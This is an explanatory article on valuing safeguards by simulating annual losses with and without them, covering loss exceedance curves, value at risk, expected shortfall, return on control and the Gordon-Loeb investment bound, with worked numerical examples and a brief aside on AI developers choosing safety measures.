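# Valuing safeguards by their simulated reduction of expected and tail loss

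## What does it mean to value a safeguard by a simulated loss curve?

A safeguard is any measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less costly, such as a sprinkler system, a backup server, or a rule that two people must sign for large payments. No organisation can afford every safeguard. One way to choose is to build a model of the losses the organisation might suffer in a year, run it once without a safeguard and once with it, and compare the results. The difference is an estimate, in money, of how much the safeguard would reduce losses, so the organisation can compare it directly with the safeguard's price.

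Valuing a safeguard by a simulated loss curve treats risk as a range of possible losses, each with its own probability. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly describes risk as the chances that losses exceed different levels. She considers the more familiar definition, probability times consequence, insufficient for many decisions. That product is an average, and a cautious decision maker gives extreme losses more weight than an average does.

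### From estimates to simulated years

A model of this kind takes as inputs how often each type of harmful event happens and how much it costs when it does. To simulate one year, the computer draws a random number of events in line with the stated frequency, draws a random cost for each event, and adds up the costs to get the year's loss. It repeats this process, usually ten thousand times or more, in a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

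Security Decision Science's *Monte Carlo Primer*, an online notebook with working code, uses the same basic method as most models of cyber risk. It draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events occur in a period, given their average rate. It draws each event's cost from a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values and a long tail of rare, very large ones. In the notebook's example, events arrive at an average rate of 0.6 a year and the median event costs about $22,000. Out of 10,000 simulated years, 54% had no loss. The average annual loss was about $101,000, and one year in twenty had losses above roughly $386,000. The median annual loss was zero, so looking at the median alone would suggest there was no risk to manage.

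The frequencies and costs may come from accident records. Where there are no records, an expert can supply a probability and a range that she is 90% sure contains the cost, and the modeller fits a distribution to that range. These inputs are the method's weak point. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, surveyed ways of scoring computer defences and proposed their own cost model. They wrote that the difficulty of finding accurate inputs is a primary drawback of their model and of all similar earlier models. Simulating more years reduces only the random noise in the result, not the error from inaccurate inputs.

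### Reading the curve

A hypothetical company faces a 50% chance each year of an incident costing $2 million and, independently, a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $500 million. With two events and fixed costs, a year can have only four outcomes, so we can work out by hand the answer that a simulation would approach.

| Kind of year | Probability | Loss | Typical count in 10,000 simulated years |
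|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 49.5% | $0 | 4,950 |
| Incident only | 49.5% | $2 million | 4,950 |
| Catastrophe only | 0.5% | $500 million | 50 |
| Both events | 0.5% | $502 million | 50 |

The expected annual loss is the average loss over all simulated years. Here it is 0.5 × $2 million plus 0.01 × $500 million, or $6 million. Almost half of the years cost nothing, almost half cost $2 million, and none costs close to $6 million. Of the $6 million, $5 million comes from an event that the company has about a 74% chance of avoiding for thirty years in a row.

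A loss exceedance curve shows, for each amount, the probability that a year's loss is at least that large. To draw one, an analyst calculates the share of simulated years with losses at or above each of a series of increasing amounts, then plots the amounts on the horizontal axis and the shares on the vertical axis. *From Measurement to Management*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, describes this as the typical way to display simulated cyber losses. The curve never rises from left to right, since every year that loses at least $10 million also loses at least $5 million.

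For the company with two kinds of loss, the curve is a staircase. It is at 50.5% for any amount up to $2 million, 1% from there to $500 million, and 0.5% from there to $502 million. A model with a range of possible costs produces a slope instead. In *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It*, the risk consultant Hubbard (2024) shows one on which yearly losses exceed $10 million with a probability of roughly 40%, and $200 million with a probability of roughly 10%.

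Two further figures describe the tail, the right-hand end of the curve. Value at risk is the loss that the company exceeds in only a stated share of years, often 5%. Suppose the analyst ranks the 10,000 simulated years from worst to best. The first hundred or so are catastrophes, but the 500th, which marks the 5% point, is an ordinary year with a $2 million incident. Value at risk at the 95% level is therefore $2 million, and it would be the same if the catastrophe cost $5 billion or were impossible.

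Expected shortfall is the average loss across a specified share of years with the highest losses. Of the worst 500 simulated years, about 100 have catastrophes, with an average loss of $501 million, and the other 400 have losses of $2 million each. The expected shortfall is the average across all 500 years, which is $101.8 million.

Security Decision Science defines expected shortfall as the average of the losses above value at risk. On a smooth loss curve, this equals the average over the worst 5% of years. The two differ on the company's stepped curve, where only catastrophes exceed the value at risk of $2 million, so the Security Decision Science definition gives $501 million. The difference matters for judging safeguards, because a safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would leave the $501 million unchanged but reduce the average over the worst 5% of years by almost half.

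A real simulation would only approximate these figures. In nine runs out of ten, 10,000 simulated years would contain between 84 and 116 catastrophes, so the estimate of expected annual loss would be between about $5.2 million and $6.8 million. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so halving it takes four times as many. Security Decision Science recommends 100,000 simulated years for figures going to a board, which would narrow this company's range to roughly $5.7 million to $6.3 million.

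### Moving the curve

Now suppose the company can buy a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The long flat stretch of the loss curve drops to half its height. Expected annual loss falls from $6 million to $3.5 million, and expected shortfall falls from $101.8 million to $51.9 million. Value at risk stays at $2 million.

The method values a safeguard by how far it moves this curve. For average losses, this can be made exact, because the area under a loss exceedance curve equals the expected annual loss. The three steps of the company's original curve have areas of $1.01 million (50.5% of $2 million), $4.98 million (1% of the next $498 million) and $0.01 million (0.5% of the last $2 million), which add up to $6 million. The area between the old curve and the new one is $2.5 million, which is the average yearly loss that the safeguard removes.

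Analysts often call the curve without the safeguard "inherent risk" and the curve with it "residual risk". Many add a third curve for the risk that management is willing to tolerate. A safeguard can reduce losses by different percentages at different points on the curve. In a second example, Security Decision Science modelled software that detects attacks on individual computers, assuming it would halve the frequency of incidents from 0.6 a year to 0.3. The loss at the 90th percentile fell by about 66% and the loss at the 95th by about 58%.

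Most organisations use a risk matrix rather than a loss curve. This is a coloured grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, which ISACA's *The Elephant in the Risk Governance Room* calls the de facto language of business risk. On a typical grid, the company's catastrophe would sit in the square for the lowest likelihood and the highest impact. If the company halves its probability, it stays in that square because there is no lower band, so the grid doesn't show the effect of a safeguard that removes $2.5 million of expected loss a year. When a safeguard does move a hazard from red to amber, the grid doesn't show whether the change was worth $10,000 or $10 million.

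Hubbard quotes two papers that make the complaint more general. L. A. Cox argued in 2008 that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. He added that they can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as they are for the company. In 2014 P. Thomas, R. Bratvold and J. E. Bickel found that risk rankings in the oil and gas industry depend unduly on arbitrary choices in the grid's design. Hubbard sells the quantitative alternative, so his choice of quotations is not neutral, but the example of the halved catastrophe shows the basic defect without them. These criticisms don't show that simulations are accurate. A badly estimated curve can also mislead, though its assumptions are explicit enough to dispute.

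### Where the method came from

In computer security, weighing a safeguard's cost against the average loss it prevents predates the use of simulated curves. The US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974) gave federal agencies a procedure for protecting their computer rooms. An agency would multiply the dollar value of each possible loss by the yearly probability of the threat, then add the results to get an "annual loss expectancy". In the worked example, power failures delay three computing tasks. A one-hour delay costs $3,000 (yearly probability 0.75), four hours $21,000 (0.31), eight hours $67,000 (0.10) and a day $260,000 (0.09), for an annual loss expectancy of $38,860. To justify buying a safeguard, its annual cost had to be less than the amount by which it reduced the expected annual loss.

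The bureau was frank about how much judgement went into such figures. It first estimated losses from fraud in three payment programs at $155,000 a year, then lowered the estimate to $20,000 after a second look at the assumptions. A fire example in the guidelines also gives an early sign of trouble with averages. A minor fire in the computer area adds $9,700 to the annual loss, while a fire that destroys the whole facility adds only $3,342 because it is so unlikely.

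Five years later the National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) simplified the arithmetic, following a method by Robert Courtney of IBM. Analysts could round both the cost and the frequency of an event to the nearest factor of ten, since the right order of magnitude was enough for most purposes. A $100 million loss once in 300 years and a $1,000 loss every day then both come to about $300,000 a year, though an agency could treat the daily loss as a running cost and could hardly do the same with the $100 million loss.

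In the 2000s the comparison became a ratio, "return on security investment". The R Street Institute's *Cyberbibliography 2019* lists a 2006 paper on it by Wes Sonnenreich and colleagues, which offers a practical quantitative model, and a 2012 introduction by the European Union's network security agency. The ratio was still based on annual loss expectancy. The FAIR Institute, which promotes quantitative analysis of cyber risk, says in *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* that the traditional formula is easy to calculate and communicate but overlooks crucial factors.

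Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen combined the ratio, which they called "return on control", with simulation in their 2016 book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. O'Reilly's *The Rapid Risk Audit*, a chapter from the second edition, starts with a model that produces a single average loss, then adds a Monte Carlo simulation to show the distribution around it, using an ordinary spreadsheet for both. Mullins's *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation* translates Hubbard and Seiersen's model into other software, where users judge a safeguard by comparing the loss curves with and without it. A manager can use such a model to rank purchases. In an illustrative table, Hubbard gives a more diverse supply chain a yearly return of 160%, better-protected data 85% and a backup facility 20%.

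However, return on control, the ratio that ranks the safeguards, uses only the average loss from each simulated curve. Two safeguards with the same cost and the same average loss would therefore rank equally, even if one prevented many small losses and the other prevented a rare, ruinous loss.

Companies that develop AI systems now face a similar choice. They can filter harmful requests, monitor what a model does while it works, limit who may use its more dangerous abilities, or delay its release. Each option has a drawback, whether expense, lost time, or legitimate requests that a filter wrongly refuses. Developers test many of these measures and might learn, for instance, what share of harmful requests a filter stops. To turn that share into an amount of harm avoided, someone has to estimate how many harmful attempts there would be, how many would succeed without the filter, and how much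 damage they would do. A few researchers have published attempts to model this, but developers usually choose without such an estimate. They therefore have little basis for saying whether a month's delay would remove more expected harm than a better filter for the same money, or whether either would make a catastrophe less likely.

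## How is the return on a safeguard calculated?

Once an analyst has simulated losses with and without a safeguard, calculating the return takes little arithmetic. Most of the work is deciding which starting point to use, which input the safeguard changes and which costs to count.

### Baseline and rerun

The calculation starts from a baseline, which is the loss the organisation faces with its present safeguards in place. If an analyst compared a new alarm with an unguarded building, the alarm would get credit for losses that the existing locks and night watchman already prevent. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) ties the baseline to a specific scenario that names what is at risk, who threatens it, which safeguards already exist and what kinds of loss could follow. "Cyber risk" is too vague to simulate, but an analyst can simulate criminals getting into a bank's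 systems through a fraudulent email and locking its data for ransom.

The analyst then decides which input the safeguard changes. An email filter reduces the frequency of harmful events, because fewer malicious messages reach employees. Encryption lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Insurance reduces what a successful attempt costs the company, and monitoring shortens the time before someone notices that an attempt has succeeded. The choice of input matters even when the average reduction in loss is the same. For the company with two kinds of loss, halving the probability of the catastrophe and halving its cost would each avoid an average of $2.5 million a year, but the worst years would be very different.

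The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) converts time to detect into money using the "velocity" of an event, the time from its start until it has done all the damage it can. Suppose an intruder needs ten days to copy all of a firm's records, and the loss grows evenly over those days. The firm suffers 80% of the full loss if staff take eight days to notice and stop the intruder, and 20% if they take two. If the intruder needs only an hour, the same improvement is worth nothing because the firm suffers the full loss either way.

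The result depends on the baseline, so an effectiveness figure from one organisation may not fit another. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cyber security cost effectiveness for business risk reduction* (2022), the average reduction in risk ranged from 7% to 35% across the safeguards, companies and attacks modelled. A transport company gained most from better defences against malicious software, while a clothing retailer facing ransomware gained most from managing how its computers were set up.

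### Safeguards that keep other safeguards working

Many safeguards change none of these inputs directly. A monthly inspection puts out no fires, but it keeps the sprinklers working. FAIR-CAM is a model for tracing such effects, and the FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* divides safeguards into three groups according to what they act on:

- Loss event controls change the frequency or size of losses themselves. Firewalls, passwords and backups belong here.
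- Variance management controls keep other safeguards in working order or restore them sooner when they fail. Examples are audits and software updates.
- Decision support controls, such as policies, training and risk analysis, affect the choices that people make about all the rest.

Some loss event controls work only as a set. To detect an intrusion, a company needs records of activity on its computers, someone or something that reviews them, and a way to tell an attack from ordinary use. If any of these is missing, detection fails, so a simulation that adds record-keeping alone should show no reduction in loss. Backups likewise don't reduce loss without recovery procedures and machines to restore the data to. The analyst therefore has to value the whole set against its whole cost, unless the company already has all the other parts, in which case adding the missing one brings the full benefit.

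The overview works through the value of a firewall that protects a web application holding customer records. A breach would cost $10 million and, with the existing safeguards, has a 10% chance of happening in the next year, so the expected loss is $1 million. For simplicity, the example treats the firewall as stopping every attack when it is in order and none when it isn't. The share of time it is in order, its reliability, depends on how often it fails and for how long:

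reliability = (1 − failures per year ÷ 365)^(average days a failure lasts)

This firewall fails twice a year. Staff check it every 90 days, so a failure lasts 45 days on average, and the formula gives a reliability of about 78%. The chance of a breach therefore falls from 10% to roughly 2%. The overview puts the firewall's value at $800,000 a year before subtracting its cost, or about $780,000 without rounding.

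The same formula can be used to value checks on the firewall. If staff checked the firewall every week, a failure would last three and a half days on average and reliability would rise to 98%. The firewall would prevent about $980,000 in losses a year. Checking weekly instead of every 90 days is therefore worth up to $200,000 a year, even though the checks themselves don't stop attacks. Training and policies are harder to value this way, because they affect many safeguards at once and organisations seldom collect data on them.

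The formula also simplifies the conditions in which safeguards operate. *Control Physiology* presents a simulation of a hospital facing ransomware, in which safeguards gradually fell out of order and had to share the repair staff's time. Over 1,000 runs, their effectiveness differed from the formula's result by about 17%, because changes in outside threats weakened several safeguards at once. When the repair budget fell below a threshold of between 5 and 10 engineer-hours a month, the expected loss rose to about 2.8 times its former level.

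### The full yearly cost

The purchase price is only part of a safeguard's cost. Stogner and Voicu add installation, staff time, training, slower systems, the handling of false alarms and eventual removal. Gonzalez-Granadillo, Ponchel and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection*, also count "collateral damages", the costs that a response to an attack creates. For instance, blocking a suspicious connection may shut out a paying customer.

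Large costs often come at the start, so the analyst has to spread them over the safeguard's life. Stogner and Voicu give the example of a bank considering an email filter that costs $700,000 to set up and $100,000 a year for three years. The total is $1 million, or about $333,000 a year. The bank expects to lose $850,000 a year to the ransomware scenario without the filter and $283,000 with it, so the filter reduces expected losses by $567,000 a year. Over three years that comes to about $1.7 million, a 70% return on the $1 million cost.

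Their reported return of 21% for the first year alone is too high because they subtract the $700,000 set-up cost from the whole baseline loss of $850,000. The filter avoids only two-thirds of that loss, or $567,000, so the first-year return is −19%.

Future savings also have to be discounted, because a dollar saved in three years is worth less than a dollar today. At the 15% yearly discount rate in the example, the bank's gain over the three years shrinks from $700,000 to about $366,000, which still makes the filter worth buying. For a consulting firm with a smaller baseline loss of $500,000, a filter that costs the same and removes 80% of the loss has a 20% return before discounting but a net loss of $15,000 after it.

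### Return on control and net benefit

With the avoided loss and the cost in hand, the analyst can compare them in two ways:

return on control = (expected loss avoided − cost) ÷ cost

net benefit = expected loss avoided − cost

Return on control has the same formula as the older "return on security investment". Some writers divide the avoided loss by the cost without first subtracting the cost. In *Monetizing vulnerabilities*, Ballestas gives the example of an intrusion detection system that costs $0.5 million and lowers expected loss from $10 million to $8 million, a reduction he describes as four times the cost. Its return on control is 300%. Both figures are correct, but buyers comparing a ratio of 4 with a return of 300% could mistake identical products for different ones. A safeguard breaks even when the ratio is 1, which is a return on control of 0%.

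The company with two kinds of loss can now choose between two safeguards. Safeguard A cuts the chance of the $2 million incident from 50% to 25% a year, and Safeguard B cuts the chance of the $500 million catastrophe from 1% to 0.6%.

| | Yearly cost | Expected loss avoided | Return on control | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | 150% | $0.3 million |
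| Safeguard B | $1 million | $2 million | 100% | $1 million |

Safeguard A has the higher return, but B has the higher net benefit. Neither measure accounts for how bad the worst years are. If the company can spend $1.2 million, it should buy both, since each avoids more loss than it costs, and together they avoid $2.5 million.

When a fixed budget covers many small purchases, the company can rank them by return on control and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. This comes close to the best result, because each dollar goes where it avoids the most loss. The rule becomes unreliable when a single purchase takes up much of the budget. Suppose the company has $1 million and A ranks first. Buying A yields a net benefit of $0.3 million and leaves $0.8 million, which is not enough for B. Buying B instead would yield a net benefit of $1 million. A safer rule is to list the combinations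 that the budget allows and pick the one with the largest total net benefit.

The $0.8 million left over after buying A could change the answer if the company had another good use for it. A and the other purchases together would beat B only if that money produced a net benefit of more than $0.7 million, a return above 87.5%. Buying more of A can't produce that much, because incidents cost the company only $1 million a year before it bought A, and A removes half of that.

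Stogner and Voicu recommend net benefit, discounted over time, for comparing different investments that compete for a limited budget. But they suggest that the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which an investment would just break even, can be a quicker guide when a company must choose one of two safeguards against the same risk. The example of A and B is a reason for caution, because when two purchases differ greatly in size, the smaller one can have the higher rate of return and still leave the company worse off than the larger one would.

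Analysts can also calculate net benefit by subtracting the simulated total cost with safeguards from the total without them, if the total with safeguards includes their price. *Quantifying the Impact of Proposed Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Beenhouwer, 2009) did this for an illustrative computer project. The average simulated cost was $40.44 million if managers accepted every risk and $37.69 million if they paid to remove the risks that were cheaper to remove than to accept. The net benefit was therefore about $2.8 million, assuming the measures would work perfectly.

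The FAIR Institute's *From Gut Feel to Gains* describes surveys and interviews in which most practitioners said they did not use return on security investment. One of their main reasons was that risks are hard to quantify.

### Why both runs need the same random draws

A simulation would only approximate the figures for A and B, and a carelessly designed one could miss A's effect. Suppose the analyst simulates 10,000 years without A and then a separate 10,000 years with it. Each run will contain about 100 catastrophes, give or take ten, and each catastrophe adds $50,000 to that run's average loss. If the run with A contains ten more catastrophes by chance, they cancel out A's benefit of $0.5 million, even though A does not affect catastrophes.

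The comparison's standard error, or the typical size of its chance error, is about $0.7 million, which is larger than the effect the analyst wants to measure. In roughly one comparison out of four, A would appear to increase the company's losses.

The analyst can remedy this by using the same random draws in both runs. For each simulated year, the computer draws one random number between 0 and 1 for the incident and another for the catastrophe. In the baseline run, an incident happens if its number is below 0.5. In the run with A, it happens only if the same number is below 0.25. A catastrophe happens in either run if its number is below 0.01, so catastrophe losses are the same in both runs and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The runs differ only in years when the incident number fell between 0.25 and 0.5, and in each of those years A prevented a $2 million loss. The standard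 error drops to about $9,000. With separate draws, the analyst would need about 66 million simulated years to get a standard error that small.

Shared draws reduce the error less for B. In 10,000 simulated years, B prevents about 40 catastrophes, and that number varies by chance, so the standard error falls only from about $0.63 million to about $0.32 million. Precise estimates for rare, very large losses require simulating more years.

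Even if both runs start from the same seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random draws, they can end up using different draws for the same year. If the program draws a cost for each event as it occurs, the run with fewer events uses fewer draws, which shifts the draws for all later years. The analyst can avoid this by generating one list of events for both runs, then removing or shrinking the events that the safeguard affects.

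In *Risk Value Analysis*, Benninghoff (2024) gives an example of what happens with separate draws. He simulated data breaches at a typical firm over 100,000 ten-year periods and compared a measure that halves the frequency of breaches with one that halves their cost. His inputs imply that each measure is worth about $17.7 million over ten years after discounting, but the simulation gave average values of $3.7 million for halving the frequency and $15.7 million for halving the cost.

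In about 15% of the decades, halving the frequency seemed to leave the firm more than $1 million worse off, because the separately drawn decade happened to contain a bigger breach. Benninghoff concluded that a security investment is "not a particularly good bet" for a manager with a horizon of five to ten years. Part of this conclusion would still hold if the simulation were corrected to use shared draws. The measure would still prevent no breach in about half of the decades, though it would never appear to cause one. The averages would also stay noisy, since a few enormous breaches dominate them.

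### The Gordon-Loeb model

Safeguards A and B each have a fixed price, but a company can often choose how much to spend, for example on hours of monitoring. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out which amount gives the largest net benefit.

In their model, an attack occurs with probability t. It succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more on security, and a successful attack costs λ. The expected loss is therefore v × t × λ. Spending an amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), which gives:

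net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × t × λ − z

The firm should keep spending as long as one more dollar lowers its expected loss by more than a dollar. The best amount to spend therefore depends on S. Gordon and Loeb assume that an invulnerable system stays invulnerable, that spending nothing leaves the chance of a successful attack unchanged, and that each additional dollar lowers that chance by less than the one before. They also assume that enough spending can bring the chance as close to zero as the firm likes. For two broad families of curves with these properties, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. It is usually well below that limit.

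A simple curve that Iannacone and Bridges use as an example helps show where the number comes from. Suppose every dollar removes the same share of whatever risk remains, and let x be the expected loss that the first dollar avoids. The best spending, as a share of the original expected loss, is then ln(x)/x. If the first dollar avoids only $1 of expected loss, the firm should spend nothing. If it avoids $20, a small outlay removes nearly all the risk, and the firm should stop at 15%. The share peaks at exactly 1/e, when x equals e.

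Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable systems. In one of their two families of curves, these systems cost so much to protect that the firm does better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable ones.

For the company's incidents, which cost $1 million a year on average, the bound is about $0.37 million, and safeguard A is well below that. The bound does not apply to B, because Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about averages, and they exclude catastrophic losses, for which that assumption would be unrealistic. Their model also covers only one period and one threat, and in it the firm can reduce its vulnerability but not the number of attacks.

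The bound does not hold for every curve that meets their assumptions, though this was at first an open question. Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples, but his curves broke the original assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then constructed curves that satisfied all of them and for which the best spending came arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the best spending came arbitrarily close to 100%.

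The company's incidents can illustrate the 50% case. Suppose complete protection would cost $1 million, and the share of risk remaining always equals the square of the share of that sum left unspent. Spending half would then leave a quarter of the risk, and spending 90% would leave a hundredth. The best amount to spend is $0.5 million, for a net benefit of $0.25 million. Stopping at the 37% bound would give a net benefit of about $0.23 million, so following this false rule would cost the company only about $0.02 million in this example.

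The bound holds under fairly general conditions, which Iannacone and Bridges credit to the mathematician Baryshnikov. The costs of separate measures must add up, each measure must remove a fixed share of the risk that the others leave, and the firm must be able to divide its measures as finely as it likes. Such a firm would buy its most efficient measures first. Willemson's curves don't fit, because later dollars on them remove a growing share of the remaining risk. The second condition is strong because it rules out safeguards that tend to fail together.

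Real purchases are rarely so divisible. A single safeguard that cost $0.9 million and ended all of the company's incidents would be worth buying, with a net benefit of $0.1 million, even though it would cost 90% of the expected loss. Stogner and Voicu nevertheless propose the 37% figure as a "guardrail" against overspending. They write that it holds under any assumptions, a claim Willemson had already disproved. In Stogner and Voicu's bank example, the email filter's $1 million price slightly exceeds the guardrail of $943,500 over three years, yet the filter has a positive net benefit even after discounting. They treat exceeding the guardrail as a prompt to look for a cheaper arrangement, which is reasonable, but a company that has already calculated a safeguard's net benefit does not need it.

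The model also takes the attacker's behaviour as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much to invest in breaking in. The attacker's investment raises the chance of a breach, so a risk-neutral defender may sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss, and the Gordon-Loeb spending level is too low for many levels of vulnerability.

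Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, address timing instead. In their model, each attack makes another more likely for a while, and security decays unless the firm keeps paying for it. They found that a firm does better by raising its spending during bursts of attacks than by following a plan fixed in advance. An analyst who draws the number of attacks from a Poisson distribution leaves these bursts out of the baseline.

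## When do average loss and tail loss rank safeguards differently?

Safeguard A ranks above safeguard B on return on control, because A avoids $2.50 of expected loss for every dollar it costs and B avoids $2. The order reverses if the company cares most about its worst years, because B makes the $500 million loss less likely. A makes the $2 million incident less likely, which hardly matters in a year when the company also loses $500 million.

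| | Neither safeguard | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $6 million | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| Value at risk, 95% level | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years | $101.8 million | $101.7 million | $61.9 million |

Per dollar of cost, A reduces the expected shortfall by 50 cents and B reduces it by about $40. Rankings by average loss and by tail loss would agree if each safeguard reduced all losses by a single percentage, because the average loss and the expected shortfall would then both fall by that percentage. The rankings can differ when safeguards affect different parts of the loss curve, as A and B do.

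B doesn't change value at risk at the 95% level, and choosing a higher level doesn't reliably fix this. At levels between 99% and 99.4%, B would appear to cut value at risk from $500 million to $2 million. At 99.5%, it would again appear to do nothing, because catastrophes would still happen in 0.6% of years.

### Why analysts prefer expected shortfall

Value at risk is only the smallest loss in the worst 5% of years, which is why Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, prefer the average over those years. Definitions of that average can disagree on a stepped loss curve like the company's. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, supply one that works for any distribution. If L is the year's loss, v the value at risk and α the share of years in the tail, it amounts to:

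expected shortfall = [average of L, counting years with L ≤ v as zero + v × (α − probability that L > v)] ÷ α

For the company, catastrophes fill only 1% of years, so the second term supplies the other 4%, at $2 million each.

The theoretical case for expected shortfall goes back to *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have. A position that can't lose money should have no positive risk. Doubling every loss should double the risk, and adding a fixed amount to every loss should raise the risk by that amount. The risk of two positions together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity. Expected shortfall has all four properties, but value at risk lacks subadditivity.

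Suppose a group owns six companies like the one in the example, with independent losses. Each has a value at risk of $2 million, for a total of $12 million. But the chance that at least one of them has a catastrophe is about 5.9% a year, so the group's value at risk is over $500 million. If each company chose safeguards by its own value at risk, none would pay for protection against a catastrophe, which dominates the group's risk. By contrast, the companies' expected shortfalls sum to about $611 million, which is more than the group's own expected shortfall of about $521 million.

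How often this matters in practice is debatable. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, found that value at risk is subadditive for most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. That is a fair reply to the theoretical argument, but value at risk misses B's effect even within a single company, where nothing has to be added up.

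### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

The definition above requires the analyst to find the value at risk first. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to calculate both at once ("conditional value at risk" is another name for expected shortfall). In the notation used here, their formula is:

expected shortfall = the smallest value, over all amounts u, of u + (average of the loss above u) ÷ α

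One can think of u as a reserve that the company sets aside at the start of the year. The company pays u for certain, plus a penalty of $20 (1 ÷ 0.05) for each dollar of average loss that the reserve fails to cover. The total is $120 million (20 × $6 million) with no reserve, $101.8 million with a $2 million reserve, and $108.2 million with a $10 million reserve. An extra dollar of reserve reduces the penalty by $20 times the chance that losses exceed the reserve, so it lowers the total as long as that chance is above 5%. The chance falls from 50.5% to 1% at $2 million, so the total is lowest there. That reserve is the value at risk, and the total at that point is the expected shortfall.

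The formula makes it practical to search for the best set of safeguards, because a computer can vary u and the choice of safeguards together instead of re-sorting the simulated years for every combination. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the approach to losses that come in discrete steps, as simulated losses do. They showed that linear programming, a fast and standard optimisation technique, can then handle many large problems. Sawik (2013) used expected shortfall to choose computer security countermeasures within a fixed budget. The best set depended on the share of years counted as the tail and on how the buyer weighed worst-case losses against average ones.

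### Putting a weight on the tail

A buyer who cares about both can combine them in one figure:

weighted benefit = fall in expected loss + w × fall in expected shortfall

The weight w is the increase in average loss, in dollars, that the buyer would accept to reduce the expected shortfall by one dollar. A's weighted benefit is $0.5 million + w × $0.1 million, at a cost of $0.2 million. B's is $2 million + w × $39.9 million, at a cost of $1 million. The two give the same benefit per dollar when w is about 0.013, and B ranks first at any larger weight. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, describe the same trade-off with weights that add up to one. On that scale, B ranks first once the tail gets more than about 1.3% of the total weight.

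B already has the larger net benefit, so in this example the weight affects only the ranking by benefit per dollar. The weight could also determine whether a safeguard is worth buying. If B cost $2.5 million a year, its cost would exceed the average loss it prevents by $0.5 million, and a company would need a weight of at least 0.0125 to justify buying it.

The effect of a weight on the ranking depends on what share of years the buyer counts as the tail. If the tail is the worst 1% of years, B lowers the expected shortfall by about $200 million, and a weight of only 0.0025 is enough to put it first. If the tail is the worst 0.5%, no weight puts B first by benefit per dollar. Even with B, the company has catastrophes in 0.6% of years, so every year in this narrower tail still has a catastrophe. B lowers the average loss in those years by $0.8 million and A lowers it by $1 million, only because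 fewer of them also include an incident. A company that looks only at its most extreme years can therefore miss a large cut in the chance of catastrophe, even if it uses expected shortfall.

### Who can justify a weight?

Simulation can't determine how much worse one large loss is than many small ones with the same total, so someone has to decide. An OECD chapter on public cost-benefit analysis describes Monte Carlo methods as practical but not especially based in welfare theory, the branch of economics concerned with how much a reduction in risk is worth to people.

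One way is to start from the buyer's aversion to risk. Mango (2006), in *Applying Actuarial Techniques in Operational Risk Modeling*, recommends that firms write down a policy on risk, and cites a 1968 method by C. S. Spetzler that infers one from which gambles managers consider equally good. A common textbook assumption is that every halving of wealth is equally bad. Under that assumption, if the company is worth $1 billion, B's benefit rises from $2 million to about $2.75 million a year, equivalent to a weight of 0.019, and B ranks first. If the company is worth $5 billion, the benefit is only $2.1 million and A stays ahead. Two companies with the same attitude to risk and the same possible losses can therefore rank the safeguards differently because one is richer.

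Managers' concerns may not follow such a smooth curve. In *Portfolio Management with the Critical Event Cost Method*, Major and Thomas (2014) sketch how an insurer's management might feel about losses of different sizes. Concern rises as losses become large enough to make the firm miss an earnings target, then to put its credit rating at risk, then to cause a downgrade. For still larger losses, concern drops to nothing because the managers consider these "doomsday" losses too big and improbable to manage.

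In their example, two customers each add about $13,000 to the insurer's average loss. In the band of losses that management considers critical, the first adds $4,800 and the second $7,500, so the first is more attractive. Much of this gap depends on where the band ends. If it also included the very largest losses, the figures would be about $7,600 and $8,500. A company that put a $500 million loss in the doomsday category, above the band, would give B no extra credit. This might suit its managers, but not the other people the catastrophe would hurt.

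The cost of capital gives a more objective figure. Suppose a lender or regulator requires the company to hold capital equal to its expected shortfall. Investors want a return on that capital, so each dollar taken off the requirement saves the company a few cents a year. Mango's rule is to undertake any safeguard that reduces capital costs by more than the safeguard's own cost. One benchmark for the rate is the cost-of-capital rate in European insurance rules, which the revised rules cut from 6% to 4.75%, according to *Solvency II Delegated Regulation Consultation* (2025). Forvis Mazars' *The Solvency II revision* gives 30 January 2027 as the latest date for the revised rules to apply.

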